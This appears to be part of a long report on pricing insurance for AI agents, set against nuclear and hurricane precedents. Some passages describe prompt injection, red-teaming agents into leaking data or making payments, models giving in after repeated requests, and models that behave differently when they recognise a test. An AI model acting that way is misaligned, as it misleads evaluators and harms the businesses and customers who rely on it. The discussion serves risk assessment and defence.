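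In National League baseball, one more year of delay also made Mahler's predictions worse, raising their typical error from 7.0 to 8.1 percentage points. Ignoring the records gave an error of about 9.5 points, so the delay removed nearly half the benefit of using them. The best weight on the latest available season fell from 68% to 51%, because a team tends to drift back toward winning half its games. AI agents have no known long-run average that an insurer could use in the same way to set a price.

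Insurers can estimate a recent year's total claims before they have all arrived by scaling up the number received so far. If a quarter of claims in older years arrived within 12 months, the insurer multiplies the number received in the first 12 months by four. But if clients become quicker to notice an AI agent's mistakes, half of the claims might arrive in that time, and the insurer would predict twice as many as it eventually receives.

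The model's drift has no direction, but claims may also grow steadily, which could be a much larger problem. If claims per policyholder double every year, a price based on claims from two years ago is a quarter of what the insurer needs. Actuaries correct for this by multiplying old claims by a trend factor, which is the growth they expect between the year of the claims and the year of the policy. Here the right factor is 2 × 2 = 4. If the insurer expects growth of 50% a year, it uses 2.25 and collects 56% of what it needs. If it uses 4 and growth has stopped, it charges four times what it needs and probably loses its customers.

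The trend is also hard to estimate from a short record, and Boor warns that a couple of random upward jumps can look like a high growth rate. Charging by use can remove part of the problem. If a customer's claims double only because its agents take twice as many actions, a price per action needs no trend factor. In Trout and colleagues' index, AI use grew faster than incidents, which suggests that much of the growth in claims could come from increased use. They also report, from AIUC's partners, that a company's use typically jumps when it moves from a pilot to full production. A price based on revenue or headcount would not reflect that jump.

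### Sudden breaks and rare large losses

Some changes are too abrupt for the model. A new release might let agents make payments, or thousands of businesses might remove human approval in the same few months. Suppose the true rate jumps from $10 to $20 and stays there. With a weight of 0.39 on each new year, the insurer's estimate is about $13.90 after one year of claims, $16.30 after two and $17.70 after three. With a weight of 0.05, the estimate is only about $11.40 after three years.

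An insurer that recognizes a break can discard the older data and start again. A jump to $20 would be obvious because it is far outside the normal scatter of yearly results. But a jump to $13 would look much like an unlucky year, and the insurer might charge too little for several years before it was sure that a break had occurred.

Rare large losses make past claims a poor guide to price even when the risk stays the same. Suppose a line of business has ordinary losses of $300,000 a year, plus a 1-in-200 chance each year of a $100 million loss. The large loss adds $500,000 to the expected yearly cost, bringing it to $800,000. But about 95% of ten-year records would contain no such loss and would average $300,000 a year. The rest would average more than $10 million a year.

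A distribution is heavy-tailed when rare, very large losses make up much of its mean. In extreme cases the variance is infinite, and neither v nor the credibility formula has any meaning. Trout and colleagues worry that losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed if developers do little to control the worst outcomes. Selling more policies would then make the insurer less safe, because each policy would add more to the potential catastrophic loss than its premium added to the money available to pay for it.

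A policy limit makes a short record much more useful for setting prices. With a $1 million limit, the insurer would pay only $1 million of the $100 million loss, and someone else would bear the other $99 million. The loss would then add only $5,000 to the insurer's yearly average, so a record without it would understate the expected cost by less than 2%. Actuaries have long known of a similar effect. Bühlmann's report discusses work by Marcel Derron on how leaving out the largest claims improves credibility.

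### When the law changes after the price is set

Courts and legislatures can change the cost of a policy years after the insurer has collected the premium. Asbestos is the standard example. For decades, insurers sold occurrence policies to companies that made or used it, at prices that allowed for few claims. The diseases often took 20 to 40 years to appear. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a US appeals court held insulation manufacturers strictly liable to a worker they had failed to warn. In *Keene v. INA* (1981), another appeals court held that a manufacturer could claim on every policy in force from a worker's first exposure until the disease appeared. These rulings changed how much insurers owed on policies from the 1950s for the same injuries, and claims data from that decade could not have predicted the change.

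Legal change may also have contributed to the US liability insurance crisis of the mid-1980s, though its role is disputed. According to *The Causes of the Insurance Crisis*, the price of commercial liability insurance rose sharply in 1985 and 1986, and some businesses, including some day care centers, could not buy it at any price. Dozens of states responded with laws that restricted lawsuits.

Trebilcock argues in *The Social Insurance-Deterrence Dilemma of Modern North American Tort Law* that changes in the rules on liability and damages had made risks harder to price. Insurers pointed out that from 1979 to 1984 the losses they paid had grown by 76% and their premiums by only 34%. But these figures are also consistent with insurers having charged too little to compete for business and then raising prices to catch up. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that opposes limits on lawsuits,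 reports that states that passed such limits did not get the lower rates supporters had promised. This is weak evidence that changes in the law did not cause the higher prices, since a cautious insurer would wait to see how courts applied the new limits before cutting its prices.

A third explanation is that large losses had used up insurers' capital, and insurers could not easily raise more from investors who knew less about the business than they did. Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, attribute this idea to the economist Ralph Winter and note that, under it, prices would rise most for the most uncertain risks. If this explanation is right, a hurricane or a stock market fall could suddenly raise insurance prices for businesses that use AI agents, even if their agents have become no more dangerous.

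The claims-made form was partly a response to losses like asbestos. In 1986 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for US insurers, introduced a claims-made version of general liability. Suppose the earlier example, with an accounting error in 2026 and a lawsuit in 2029, ends in a settlement in 2031. An insurer that sold an occurrence policy in 2026 had to guess what the law would be five years later. An insurer that sells a claims-made policy in 2029 has to look only two years ahead, because it already knows about any rulings from the first three. In the drift model with q = 1, those three years would have added 3 to the error variance, and the policyholder now bears that uncertainty instead of the insurer.

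The law on AI agents is likely to change while today's policies are still open. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* (2026), the actuary Li considers it settled that the law attributes an agent's actions to the people or companies behind it. That does not settle which company pays. In July 2024, a California court let a discrimination case go ahead against Workday, whose software employers used to screen job applicants, and held that both Workday and an employer could be directly liable. In May 2025, the court allowed the case to proceed as a nationwide collective action. An insurer that had covered a similar software company a few years earlier might well have assumed that only the employer would face such claims.

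### What insurers charge for not knowing

Insurers generally charge extra when they are unsure how likely a loss is. Kunreuther and colleagues surveyed actuaries, underwriters (who decide which risks to accept and at what price) and reinsurers to measure how much extra they charge.

A survey mailed to 1,165 members of the Casualty Actuarial Society drew 463 usable responses. One question asked them to price a warranty on 100,000 computer components, each of which would cost $100 to repair. Some actuaries were told that the chance of failure was 1%, and others that 1% was the best estimate but experts disagreed widely. When failures were independent, the median price per component was $1.05 with the known probability and $2 with the ambiguous one. When either all the components would fail or none would, the median was $1.22 with the known probability and about $11 with the ambiguous one. A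 price of $11 would match the expected repair cost only if the chance of failure were 11%. These medians are fairly rough, because only 14 to 22 actuaries answered each version.

The survey of underwriters covered a single policy with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss, so the expected loss was $10,000. Underwriters at 43 companies returned 171 questionnaires. In some versions the probability was ambiguous, in some the loss could be anything from $0 to $2 million, and in some both were true. Kunreuther and colleagues reported the answers as dollars of cover per dollar of premium, which convert to these prices:

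| Risk | Both known | Ambiguous probability | Uncertain loss | Both uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed | $15,900 | $24,400 | $17,900 | $27,000 |
| Earthquake damage to a factory | $19,600 | $23,300 | $23,800 | $29,400 |
| Leak from an underground chemical tank | $17,500 | $27,000 | $24,400 | $32,300 |

Underwriters were told to leave out expenses and profit, yet they charged well over the expected loss even when the risk was fully specified. For the tank, an ambiguous probability added another 54% to the price.

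Reinsurers showed a similar pattern, although only 9% of them replied. For a batch of defective products, the closest case to AI liability, they charged about 1.7 times the expected loss when they knew both numbers and 3.4 times when they knew neither. In follow-up interviews, they said they would usually cover an unfamiliar risk, or one on which experts disagreed, at a higher price. They tended to refuse at any price if they doubted the quality of the information or suspected that someone was withholding something important. AI agents may well fall into this second group. Li writes that the records of what an agent did are sparse and that its behavior can differ from one run to the next.

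There is a good argument that some of the extra charge is prudent. If an insurer has the wrong probability for one policy, it is probably wrong about all similar policies too, and it needs capital for that possibility. *Ambiguity and insurance* formalizes this with an insurer that maximizes profit but must keep its chance of ruin low across a range of estimates. Such an insurer generally needs at least as much capital when the estimates are more ambiguous, and it has to charge for that capital.

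The earlier portfolio of 1,000 businesses, with 20 expected claims and $1.2 million of capital, shows roughly how large this charge should be. Suppose the true expected number of claims is equally likely to be 10 or 30. The average is still 20, but to survive all but the worst year in 200, the insurer now has to be able to pay 43 claims, which takes about $2.3 million of capital. To earn the same 13% return on that capital, it would have to raise the premium about 6%, from $3,200 to about $3,380. A wider range of estimates would justify a larger increase, but 6% is far below 54%.

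Capital explains even less of the charge in the experiments. If one expert puts the chance of a loss at 10% and an equally credible one puts it at 30%, the insurer's chance of paying on a single policy is 20%, the same as if both had said 20%. The underwriters were pricing a single policy, and the actuaries' $11 warranty was in effect a single risk too, because all of the components would fail together or not at all.

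The underwriters may have had other reasons. When experts disagree, the insurer with the lowest estimate of losses offers the lowest price and wins the customer, so a sensible insurer allows for the chance that its own estimate is too low. Managers also have personal reasons to be careful, because an insolvency could end their careers, whereas shareholders can spread their money across many companies.

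Part of the charge is probably error, especially when several people add to the same price. One actuary in the survey multiplied the expected loss by 1.25 and labeled this a "conf factor". If an actuary, an underwriter and a reinsurer each add 25% without knowing about the others, the price rises by 95%. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that insurers have staff record their adjustments so that others do not repeat them. Real charges may be smaller than those in the surveys, which used hypothetical cases where respondents could not lose customers by quoting too much.

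An excessive charge can prevent a market from forming. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance*, Hogarth and Kunreuther (1989) found that people, including professional actuaries, disliked ambiguity more when they priced insurance as a firm than as a consumer. Buyers will pay extra to insure against an unlikely and poorly understood loss, but perhaps not as much as sellers want. Gallagher Re warns that if nobody can test a model, insurers "end up pricing uncertainty rather than risk" (quoted in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*).

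### Repricing every year

Most liability policies last a year, so an insurer can correct its price annually. In the drift model with q = 1, an insurer that updates every year keeps its error variance at about 2.6. If it promised the same price for five years, the variance would reach about 6.6 by the fifth year.

But a higher price next year does not recover this year's losses. In the earlier example where claim frequency doubled during the year, the insurer could have become insolvent before the first renewal. Trout and colleagues point out that a policyholder's risk can change materially between a policy's start and its renewal, as the business changes its agents and controls. If claims double every year and the insurer charges last year's cost, it will collect half of what it needs each year, however promptly it reprices.

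Shorter policies would help only modestly. Suppose the insurer reprices every quarter and sees every claim immediately. Each quarter has a quarter of the year's drift variance but also a quarter of the claims, so the noise variance of its results is four times as large. With q = 1 and v = 4 for a full year, the error variance falls from about 2.6 to 2.1. Repricing more often does not produce more claims to learn from, and it does not make claims that arrive three years late arrive any sooner.

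## Estimating losses from tests and usage instead of claims

Claims for harm caused by AI agents arrive slowly, but an insurer can put an agent through thousands of simulated jobs in a few days and count its mistakes. Trout and colleagues want insurers to base prices largely on such tests and on records of how much each customer uses its agents. Unlike claims, which reflect what other systems did some years ago, the tests measure the customer's own system as it works today. The main difficulty is estimating how much real people will claim from a count of simulated mistakes.

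### The AIUC formula

The AIUC report gives a schematic formula for the price:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading) / (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give expected losses, as in the earlier formula, and the next three adjust that figure up or down.

| Term | Meaning | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Average cost of a failure | Past incidents, similar human mistakes, red teaming |
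| Probability | Chance of a failure per unit of use | Performance tests |
| Exposure | Amount of use | Usage records, or revenue if there are none |
| System specification | Adjustment for the agent's design and safeguards | Audits and technical reviews |
| Sector | Adjustment for the customer's industry | Mostly judgment |
| Accumulation loading | Extra charge for failures that hit many customers at once | Mostly judgment |
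| Profit margin | Share of the premium left as profit | The insurer's choice |

To estimate severity, Trout and colleagues suggest starting with the cost of similar human mistakes. A company probably owes customers about the same whether an employee or a chatbot leaked their records. Red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, helps estimate the worst cases. Testers might try to talk an agent into revealing private data or making an unauthorized payment, and record how much damage they cause.

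The probability of failure comes from performance tests, in which testers give the agent the work it will actually do, such as answering typical customer questions, and count how often it fails. Benchmarks give every model the same questions, so they are more useful for comparing models than for pricing insurance for one business's agent. When several agents work together, testers can also deliberately corrupt one agent's output and see whether the others catch the error or spread it.

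The adjustment for system specification lowers the price for better-designed systems. For example, many agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. Some defenses try to spot suspicious text, but a clever attacker can get past them. Others, such as CaMeL, give a firmer guarantee by keeping outside text separate from the commands that control the agent. Trout and colleagues think the price should reflect that difference. They note that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, and that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% after engineering inspections.

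Even as a sketch, the formula is missing a term for commission, taxes and claim handling, which made up a good part of the $3,200 premium in the earlier example. It may also count safeguards twice. If testers run the agent with its safeguards switched on, the failure rate already reflects them, and a further discount would make the price too low. The sector adjustment likewise counts the sector twice if the severity estimate already comes from that sector.

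The accumulation loading is the least certain term. Trout and colleagues believe this risk is currently low, or that insurers can manage it with exclusions, but expect it to grow quickly. A simple multiplier also fits it badly, because the capital an insurer needs for a shared failure depends on how many of its other customers use the same model, and no test of one customer's agent can measure that.

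### Three errors in 10,000 contacts

Suppose a company wants cover for a customer service agent that handles 2 million contacts a year. The insurer simulates 10,000 contacts and finds three costly errors, such as promising a refund that the company doesn't owe. At that rate, the agent would make about 600 costly errors a year. Most customers won't notice the error or won't pursue it. If one error in 50 leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $5,000, then

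600 × 1/50 × $5,000 = $60,000

Suppose the insurer takes 10% off for good safeguards, adds 20% because the company sells financial products, and adds 10% for accumulation. That brings the figure to $71,280. With a 5% profit margin, the formula gives a premium of about $75,000. If commission and taxes also take 20% of the premium, as in the earlier example, the premium rises to about $95,000.

These figures are imprecise because they rest on only three errors, and luck can easily push a count that small above or below the agent's true average. The 95% range for that average is 0.62 to 8.8 errors per 10,000 contacts. Each error per 10,000 contacts adds $20,000 to expected losses, so the range for expected losses is roughly $12,000 to $175,000.

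The insurer can narrow this range by running more tests. If the error rate stayed the same, the results would look like this:

| Simulated contacts | Costly errors | 95% range for expected losses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 | $12,000 to $175,000 |
| 100,000 | 30 | $40,000 to $86,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 300 | $53,000 to $67,000 |

If the company had the expected 12 claims in a year and each cost exactly $5,000, those claims would give a range of about $31,000 to $105,000. So 100,000 simulated contacts provide more statistical information than a year of claims, and the insurer gets it before selling the policy.

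But more tests improve only the estimate of the error rate, so even excellent tests can't fully replace claims. The other two numbers, one claim per 50 errors and $5,000 per claim, have to come from somewhere else. Expected losses would be $150,000 if one error in 20 led to a claim, but only $15,000 if one in 200 did. That range is nearly as wide as the original one, and simulating a million contacts wouldn't narrow it. The insurer might estimate the claim rate from complaints about human staff, but customers may be quicker or slower to complain about a machine.

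A test with no failures at all is also easy to misread. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for a small p gives

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 contacts with no costly errors, the insurer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. That is the same rate as in the example, so an agent that made no costly errors in testing might still make 600 a year.

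### When test results mislead

The arithmetic so far assumes that the agent fails as often in tests as at work. It may well fail more often at work, because real customers are angry, confused, or trying to get something they aren't entitled to, and they keep asking after a refusal. Trout and colleagues point out that a model that refuses a request at first may comply by the tenth attempt, so a test made of single questions would miss such failures.

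Some models can recognize when they are being tested and behave differently. If an agent made a tenth as many errors in tests as it did with real customers, the true expected loss in the example would be $600,000. Running a million simulated contacts would then only make the insurer more confident in the wrong estimate. As a partial check, people can review a random sample of real conversations and compare the error rate with the simulated rate. This works only once the agent is in use, and only if reviewers can spot the errors.

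The agent may also change after the test. If its error rate rises smoothly and doubles by the end of the year, the average rate over the year is 44% higher than the one the insurer measured at the start. Retesting every quarter and adjusting the price each time reduces that gap to about 9%. Frequent tests would partly make up for the late claims in the drift model. The agent could still change suddenly between tests, for example if the company gives it access to payments the week after it passes.

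Rare, severe failures are probably the hardest problem. Suppose that once in a million contacts, the agent does something that costs $1 million. The company should expect two such losses a year, totaling $2 million, more than 30 times the $60,000 from ordinary errors. Yet a test of 10,000 contacts would miss this failure 99% of the time. Even a million contacts without such a failure would not rule out a rate of three per million, or six such losses a year.

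Red teaming can find rare failures faster because testers go looking for them. The worst failure they find is only a lower bound on how severe losses can be, since another team might have tried something that caused a worse one. Trout and colleagues' claim that red teaming bounds the upper end of severity therefore seems too strong. Red teaming also gives little idea of how likely failures are, because real customers don't behave like professional attackers, and real attackers choose their targets.

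Limits built into the surrounding software bound losses more reliably. If a company's payment system rejects any refund above $500, the agent cannot issue a $50,000 refund, even if a customer persuades it to try. An underwriter may therefore learn more about the largest losses from a list of what the agent can access than from its test scores.

### Pricing from an agent's logs

Logs of an agent's real work avoid some of the problems with simulations. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose a way to price cover from these logs, which record each command the agent runs and each tool it uses. They argue that an insurer can learn little about the risk from the model's name. The same command might be harmless in a test copy of some software and ruinous in a bank.

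The method scores every action in a log by how many files or people it affects, how uncertain the agent was, when in the job it happened, and how clearly the log would show that the agent caused any harm. It then multiplies that score by a number from 0 to 1 for how hard the action is to undo. Reading a file gets 0, so it adds no risk, and permanently deleting one gets 1. The score for the whole job combines the average action score with the scores of the most dangerous actions, so that hundreds of safe commands don't average out one terrible one. A formula converts the job's score into a probability of failure, which the method combines with the customer's assets and policy terms to calculate an expected claim.

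Xu and colleagues work through a case in which an agent repairs some code and then updates a company's live database. Eight of its ten actions get a risk score of zero, and the database update accounts for most of the total. They estimate a 22.1% chance of failure. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453, and the premium, which includes a charge for the worst outcomes, is $12,324. Elsewhere in their model, human review of a job at a software company costs $80, so at those prices almost any company would rather pay for the review than the insurance.

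A test of the method used 25,000 invented jobs for four types of customer, from businesses whose agents only read documents to financial firms with an average of $250,000 at risk. Charging every customer the same price missed the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per job. It overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per job and undercharged some financial firms by as much as $55,000. Pricing from logs cut the average error to $569.

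The size of this improvement comes mostly from how Xu and colleagues built the simulation. For each invented job, their program drew a hidden probability of failure. It added random noise to that probability to generate the log's risk features, and multiplied the same probability by an average cost to get the expected loss, so the logs could predict the losses. The result shows that the method can recover a signal when the logs contain one, but not that real logs contain one nearly as strong.

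The evidence from real logs is much weaker. Xu and colleagues tested the risk score on 5,000 logs from SWE-smith, a public collection of coding agents' attempts at software tasks. It reached an AUC of 0.637, meaning a randomly chosen failure would score higher than a randomly chosen success about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A more complex model trained on the order of the agents' actions reached only 0.676. Most of these coding failures would never lead to a claim.

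Xu and colleagues also had an expert check the risk labels on 300 real logs, and the expert accepted 295 without changes. But the labels were already filled in, and an expert is more likely to agree with existing labels than to choose the same ones independently. In the reviewed file, the reasoning behind the estimated loss is marked as fully sound in only 53.7% of cases and partly sound in the rest. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the audit does not confirm the dollar amounts.

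Xu and colleagues also used 1,000 real coding logs to simulate a way of preventing losses, a rule that sends a job for review when the expected saving is more than the cost of the review. It sent 18.8% of jobs for review and cut the average loss in the worst 5% of jobs by 72%, to about $3,100. A simpler rule that stopped every deletion, database change and payment reviewed 25.7% of jobs and left that average at about $5,000. Pricing from logs did not reduce these losses, since a premium only changes who pays. Xu and colleagues' rules again determined the losses, and also how much harm a review was assumed to prevent. The comparison suggests that selective review is more efficient than a list of banned commands, but the 72% isn't a forecast of what a real business would save.

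Xu and colleagues also prove that, after a certain number of past jobs, an insurer that uses logs will, with high probability, price more accurately than one that knows only which product the customer uses. The number of jobs needed rises with the number of features in the logs, and an agent that can do anything produces logs that are too varied to compare, so they recommend insuring agents only in narrow roles with fixed permissions.

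The theorem assumes that jobs are independent and identically distributed, so past and future jobs must come from the same mix of risks. That assumption fails when a business switches to a new model or gives its agent a new tool. An insurer might need 10,000 comparable jobs and finish collecting them just as the business replaces the agent. The number of jobs needed also grows with the fourth power of the largest possible loss, so rare, expensive failures make it much harder to collect enough.

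Premiums may be too low even when the estimates for each customer are accurate. In another simulation, Xu and colleagues used the same charge for bad outcomes as in the database example, and premiums covered claims and administration in only 23.8% of trials. A charge more than three times as large raised that share to 79.8%, but fewer customers were willing to buy.

### Audits, retests and metered premiums

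Because a single test quickly goes out of date, Trout and colleagues want insurers to rely on standards that require repeated tests. One such standard is AIUC-1, which AIUC released in 2025 for businesses that use AI agents. An auditor checks the company's technical safeguards, incident procedures and legal policies. To be certified, the agent also has to reach set scores in performance tests, which are repeated every quarter. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter.

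The better-known ISO 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization, covers all kinds of machine learning and focuses on how a company manages them. It requires reliability testing but sets no minimum score, and revisions take years. This comparison comes from the AIUC report, and AIUC benefits if insurers prefer its standard. The report's other co-authors checked that section for accuracy but took no position on whether AIUC-1 is better. AIUC-1 has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models, although those companies' updates could change every agent it certifies.

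Quarterly retests are useful only if they are large enough. In the example with three errors in 10,000 contacts, suppose the next quarter's test finds six. The agent may have become twice as risky, but an agent that had not changed would still produce six or more errors about 8% of the time. With 100,000 contacts, a rise from 30 errors to 60 would leave almost no doubt that the risk had increased. Developers can also tune their agents to pass a test that is repeated, so testers need to keep changing the questions.

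The insurer must also be able to act on a bad result. Trout and colleagues suggest giving customers time to fix problems before a second round of tests. Customers that don't would pay more or lose their cover at renewal. If a policy fixes the price until December, the insurer can't raise it after a failed test in March.

Usage-based premiums would rise as an agent does more work. In the example, the insurer would charge three cents per contact for losses, so if contacts grew from 2 million to 6 million, it would collect $180,000 instead of $60,000. Workers' compensation insurers already do something similar. They charge a deposit based on expected payroll and adjust it after the year ends.

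Model providers and cloud companies already hold much of the information an insurer would need. Trout and colleagues hope insurers will form partnerships to get it, much as some car insurers collect driving data. Providers could report how many requests a customer makes, which model version it uses and whether it has turned off content filters. More detailed logs could show how often the customer's AI agent sends payments or changes outside systems, and whether people approve those actions when they are supposed to. Customers would have to agree to share this, and some will not want their insurer to see so much of their business.

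Most of this is a proposal, and there is far less public information on what ordinary insurers ask for in 2026 than on what AIUC thinks they should ask for. Trout and colleagues write that insurers typically estimate exposure from revenue or company size, and that a thorough review of an AI system takes too much manual work for many customers. They also cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses said they had mature controls for autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, but they suggest that many underwriters don't examine their policyholders' AI risk closely.

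Trout and colleagues recommend that underwriters ask mostly simple questions, such as whether the agent deals with customers, whether it carries out actions or only suggests them, and who checks its work. They also recommend asking whether the person in charge of AI risk can explain basic precautions such as the "rule of two". Under this rule, an agent may do at most two of three things: read material from untrusted sources, see private data, and make important changes or communicate with the outside world. An agent that can do all three could read a malicious email, collect customers' records and send them to the attacker.

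### How nuclear insurers priced without claims

Insurers have previously priced dangerous new technology without claims data. When American insurers began covering nuclear power plants in 1957, no commercial reactor had ever had a serious accident. Trout (2025), also the AIUC report's lead author, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the insurers estimated the risk better than the government did. According to the paper, their premiums implied about one serious incident in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A government study had estimated one in 20,000 reactor-years.

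The two numbers measure different things. The 1 in 400 is an estimate of how often an accident would force a plant to close for good. It comes from Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They worked backward from what insurers charged in 1981, as the insurers had never published a probability. The insurers set those prices two years after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, so they had the benefit of hindsight. The 1 in 20,000 comes from the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 and is the chance that a reactor's core melts. Chernick and colleagues warned that the figures were "not strictly comparable", partly because an accident can wreck a plant without melting its core.

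Wood's *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* gives a fairer comparison, using prices from before the accident. In 1973 Herbert Denenberg, a former insurance commissioner of Pennsylvania, testified at a licensing hearing for the Three Mile Island plant that each extra million dollars of cover had its own price. For cover between $20 million and $40 million, insurers charged $1,625 per million, of which about 58%, or $942.50, was available to pay claims. Insurers would therefore break even if losses reached that range about once in 1,060 reactor-years.

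Three Mile Island led to $25 million in damage claims, which falls in that range. According to Wood, the Reactor Safety Study implied that an accident this costly would happen once in 33,000 reactor-years, but it happened after about 500.

| Source of estimate | Event | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers' 1981 prices | Accident that closes a plant for good | About 1 in 400, with extremes of 1 in 200 and 1 in 750 |
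| Reactor Safety Study | Core melt | 1 in 20,000 |
| Insurers' 1973 prices | About $25 million of damage to outsiders | 1 in 1,060 |
| Reactor Safety Study | About $25 million of damage to outsiders | 1 in 33,000 |

The chance of at least one such accident in 500 reactor-years was 38% if the insurers' rate of 1 in 1,060 was right, but only 1.5% if the government's rate was right. One accident in that time is good evidence that the government's rate was too low, but it doesn't establish that the insurers' rate was accurate, because it is consistent with any true rate from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000.

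The insurers' prices may have reflected a minimum charge rather than a probability. Wood reports that the manager of the nuclear insurance pools said no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per million dollars of cover. Such a minimum would make accidents look fairly likely even if insurers thought them almost impossible. The prices may also include an extra charge for uncertainty. In the earlier survey, reinsurers charged 3.4 times the expected loss when they knew neither its probability nor its size. If nuclear insurers did the same in 1981, the 1 in 400 estimate would fall to about 1 in 1,400.

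Current nuclear premiums show how misleading this kind of inference can be. The NRC puts the average liability premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million in 2025, and according to the American Nuclear Society, large reactors must carry $500 million of this cover. Dividing the premium by the cover implies a 1 in 450 chance of a full loss each year. With more than 90 reactors in the United States, a $500 million loss would then occur about every five years, but none ever has. Part of the premium pays for expenses and smaller claims, and Chernick and colleagues noted that insurers refunded some unused money after ten years.

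An AI insurer could repeat the government study's mistake. The study's engineers listed the events that could start an accident, traced what might follow from each and added up the probabilities. Wood points out that nobody can be sure such a list is complete, and that every omission makes the total too low. If an insurer adds up failures from a set of tests, its total will likewise leave out any failure that nobody thought to test for. Nuclear insurers relied on judgment and added a generous margin. The precedent therefore supports pricing without claims, but also charging more than the test results imply.

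A wrong estimate would also have done nuclear insurers little financial harm. Chernick and colleagues calculated that the worst possible loss to the main insurance pool in 1980 would have been $460 million, half of which foreign reinsurers would have paid. The other half was about 4% of one year's profits for the pool members in the study. The pool also covered only about 70 reactors. These changed so slowly that a judgment about a plant in 1973 still largely applied in 1979, whereas one about an AI agent may need revising within months.

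## How hurricane and wildfire modelers dealt with a changing climate

Like nuclear insurers, home insurers in Florida face losses that could bankrupt them but are too rare to appear in a few decades of claims. Since the 1990s they have priced hurricane risk with catastrophe models, which simulate many possible disasters and estimate the cost of each. Climate change then cast doubt on whether old storm records still described the risk, so modelers had to decide how much to rely on them.

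### Why Hurricane Andrew ended the use of claims averages

Hurricane Andrew struck just south of Miami on August 24, 1992. It cost insurers about $15.5 billion, several times as much as any earlier hurricane, and around ten of them failed. Allstate survived, but its claims exceeded all the profit it had ever made in Florida.

Most insurers had priced hurricane insurance by averaging a few decades of storm claims, and those decades happened to have few hurricanes. Florida had 0.24 hurricanes a year from 1970 to 1994, compared with 0.65 a year since 1900 (Lonfat, Boissonnade and Muir-Wood, 2007, *Atlantic basin, U.S. and Caribbean landfall activity rates over the 2006–2010 period*). The coast also had fewer and cheaper buildings when those claims were made, so even a typical storm in 1992 would have cost far more than the average of past claims.

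Karen Clark built the first hurricane model some years before Hurricane Andrew and founded a company, later called AIR Worldwide, to sell it. As Andrew came ashore, she warned clients that losses might exceed $13 billion, which many found hard to believe. Insurers adopted models quickly after the storm. In 1995 Florida's legislature created a commission of experts to decide which models insurers could use to justify their home insurance prices.

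### The four parts of a catastrophe model

A catastrophe model starts with a list of simulated events, each with a yearly rate. A hurricane model contains thousands of simulated storms, with a track for each and a wind speed at every place it passes. The insurer supplies the location, construction and rebuilding cost of each building it covers. Damage curves estimate what share of a building's value a given wind would destroy. Finally, the model applies the policy terms, such as deductibles and limits, to work out how much of the damage the insurer pays. Lonfat and colleagues count the local winds as a separate part of the model and treat the property data as outside it, but the calculation is the same.

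Suppose a very small model of one state's insured losses contains three storms. Multiplying each loss by its yearly rate and adding the results gives the average annual loss. If scientists decide that a warmer ocean has made the two rarer storms 30% more frequent, the modeler changes two numbers and adds again:

| Loss from the storm | Old yearly rate | Average cost per year | New yearly rate | Average cost per year |
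|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.10 | $0.10 billion | 0.10 | $0.10 billion |
| $10 billion | 0.02 | $0.20 billion | 0.026 | $0.26 billion |
| $50 billion | 0.004 | $0.20 billion | 0.0052 | $0.26 billion |
| **Total** | | **$0.50 billion** | | **$0.62 billion** |

The average rises by 24%. An insurer can price a changed climate by reweighting the events it has already simulated, without simulating new storms or repeating studies of how roofs fail.

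The same change can affect capital much more than price. Under the old rates, a $50 billion loss happens once in 250 years, so insurers preparing for the worst year in 200 would plan for $10 billion. Under the new rates, it happens once in 192 years, and they would have to plan for $50 billion. A model with thousands of storms smooths out most of that jump, but modest revisions still change these figures. Clark complained to PropertyCasualty360 (2011) that insurers drop customers to meet such a target, then find that the next revision changes it and that they canceled the wrong policies.

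### RMS asks four scientists about the next five years

The hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005 cost insurers more than $80 billion, according to Clark (2009). Until then, modelers had based storm rates on the average since about 1900. Risk Management Solutions (RMS), a leading modeling company, decided that this average was out of date because the Atlantic had been unusually active since 1995. RMS's chief research officer, Robert Muir-Wood, said in Institutional Investor's *RMS estimates 40% increase in modelled hurricane losses* that a historical average "works fine if the underlying climatology is stable".

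Scientists disagreed about whether hurricane activity had risen because of a natural cycle, which would eventually reverse, or because of global warming. RMS therefore used expert elicitation, a formal way of turning specialists' judgments into numbers. In October 2005 it brought together four hurricane scientists and asked them how many storms to expect from 2006 to 2010. Lonfat and colleagues, who all worked for RMS, write that the company did not tell the scientists how their answers would affect insurers' finances.

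For the whole Atlantic, the panel gave 90% of the weight to the years since 1995 and 10% to the average since 1950. In credibility terms, it had decided that the climate had shifted and that older records deserved little weight. The resulting estimate was 3.9 major hurricanes (those with winds of at least 111 mph) a year, compared with a long-term average of 2.7.

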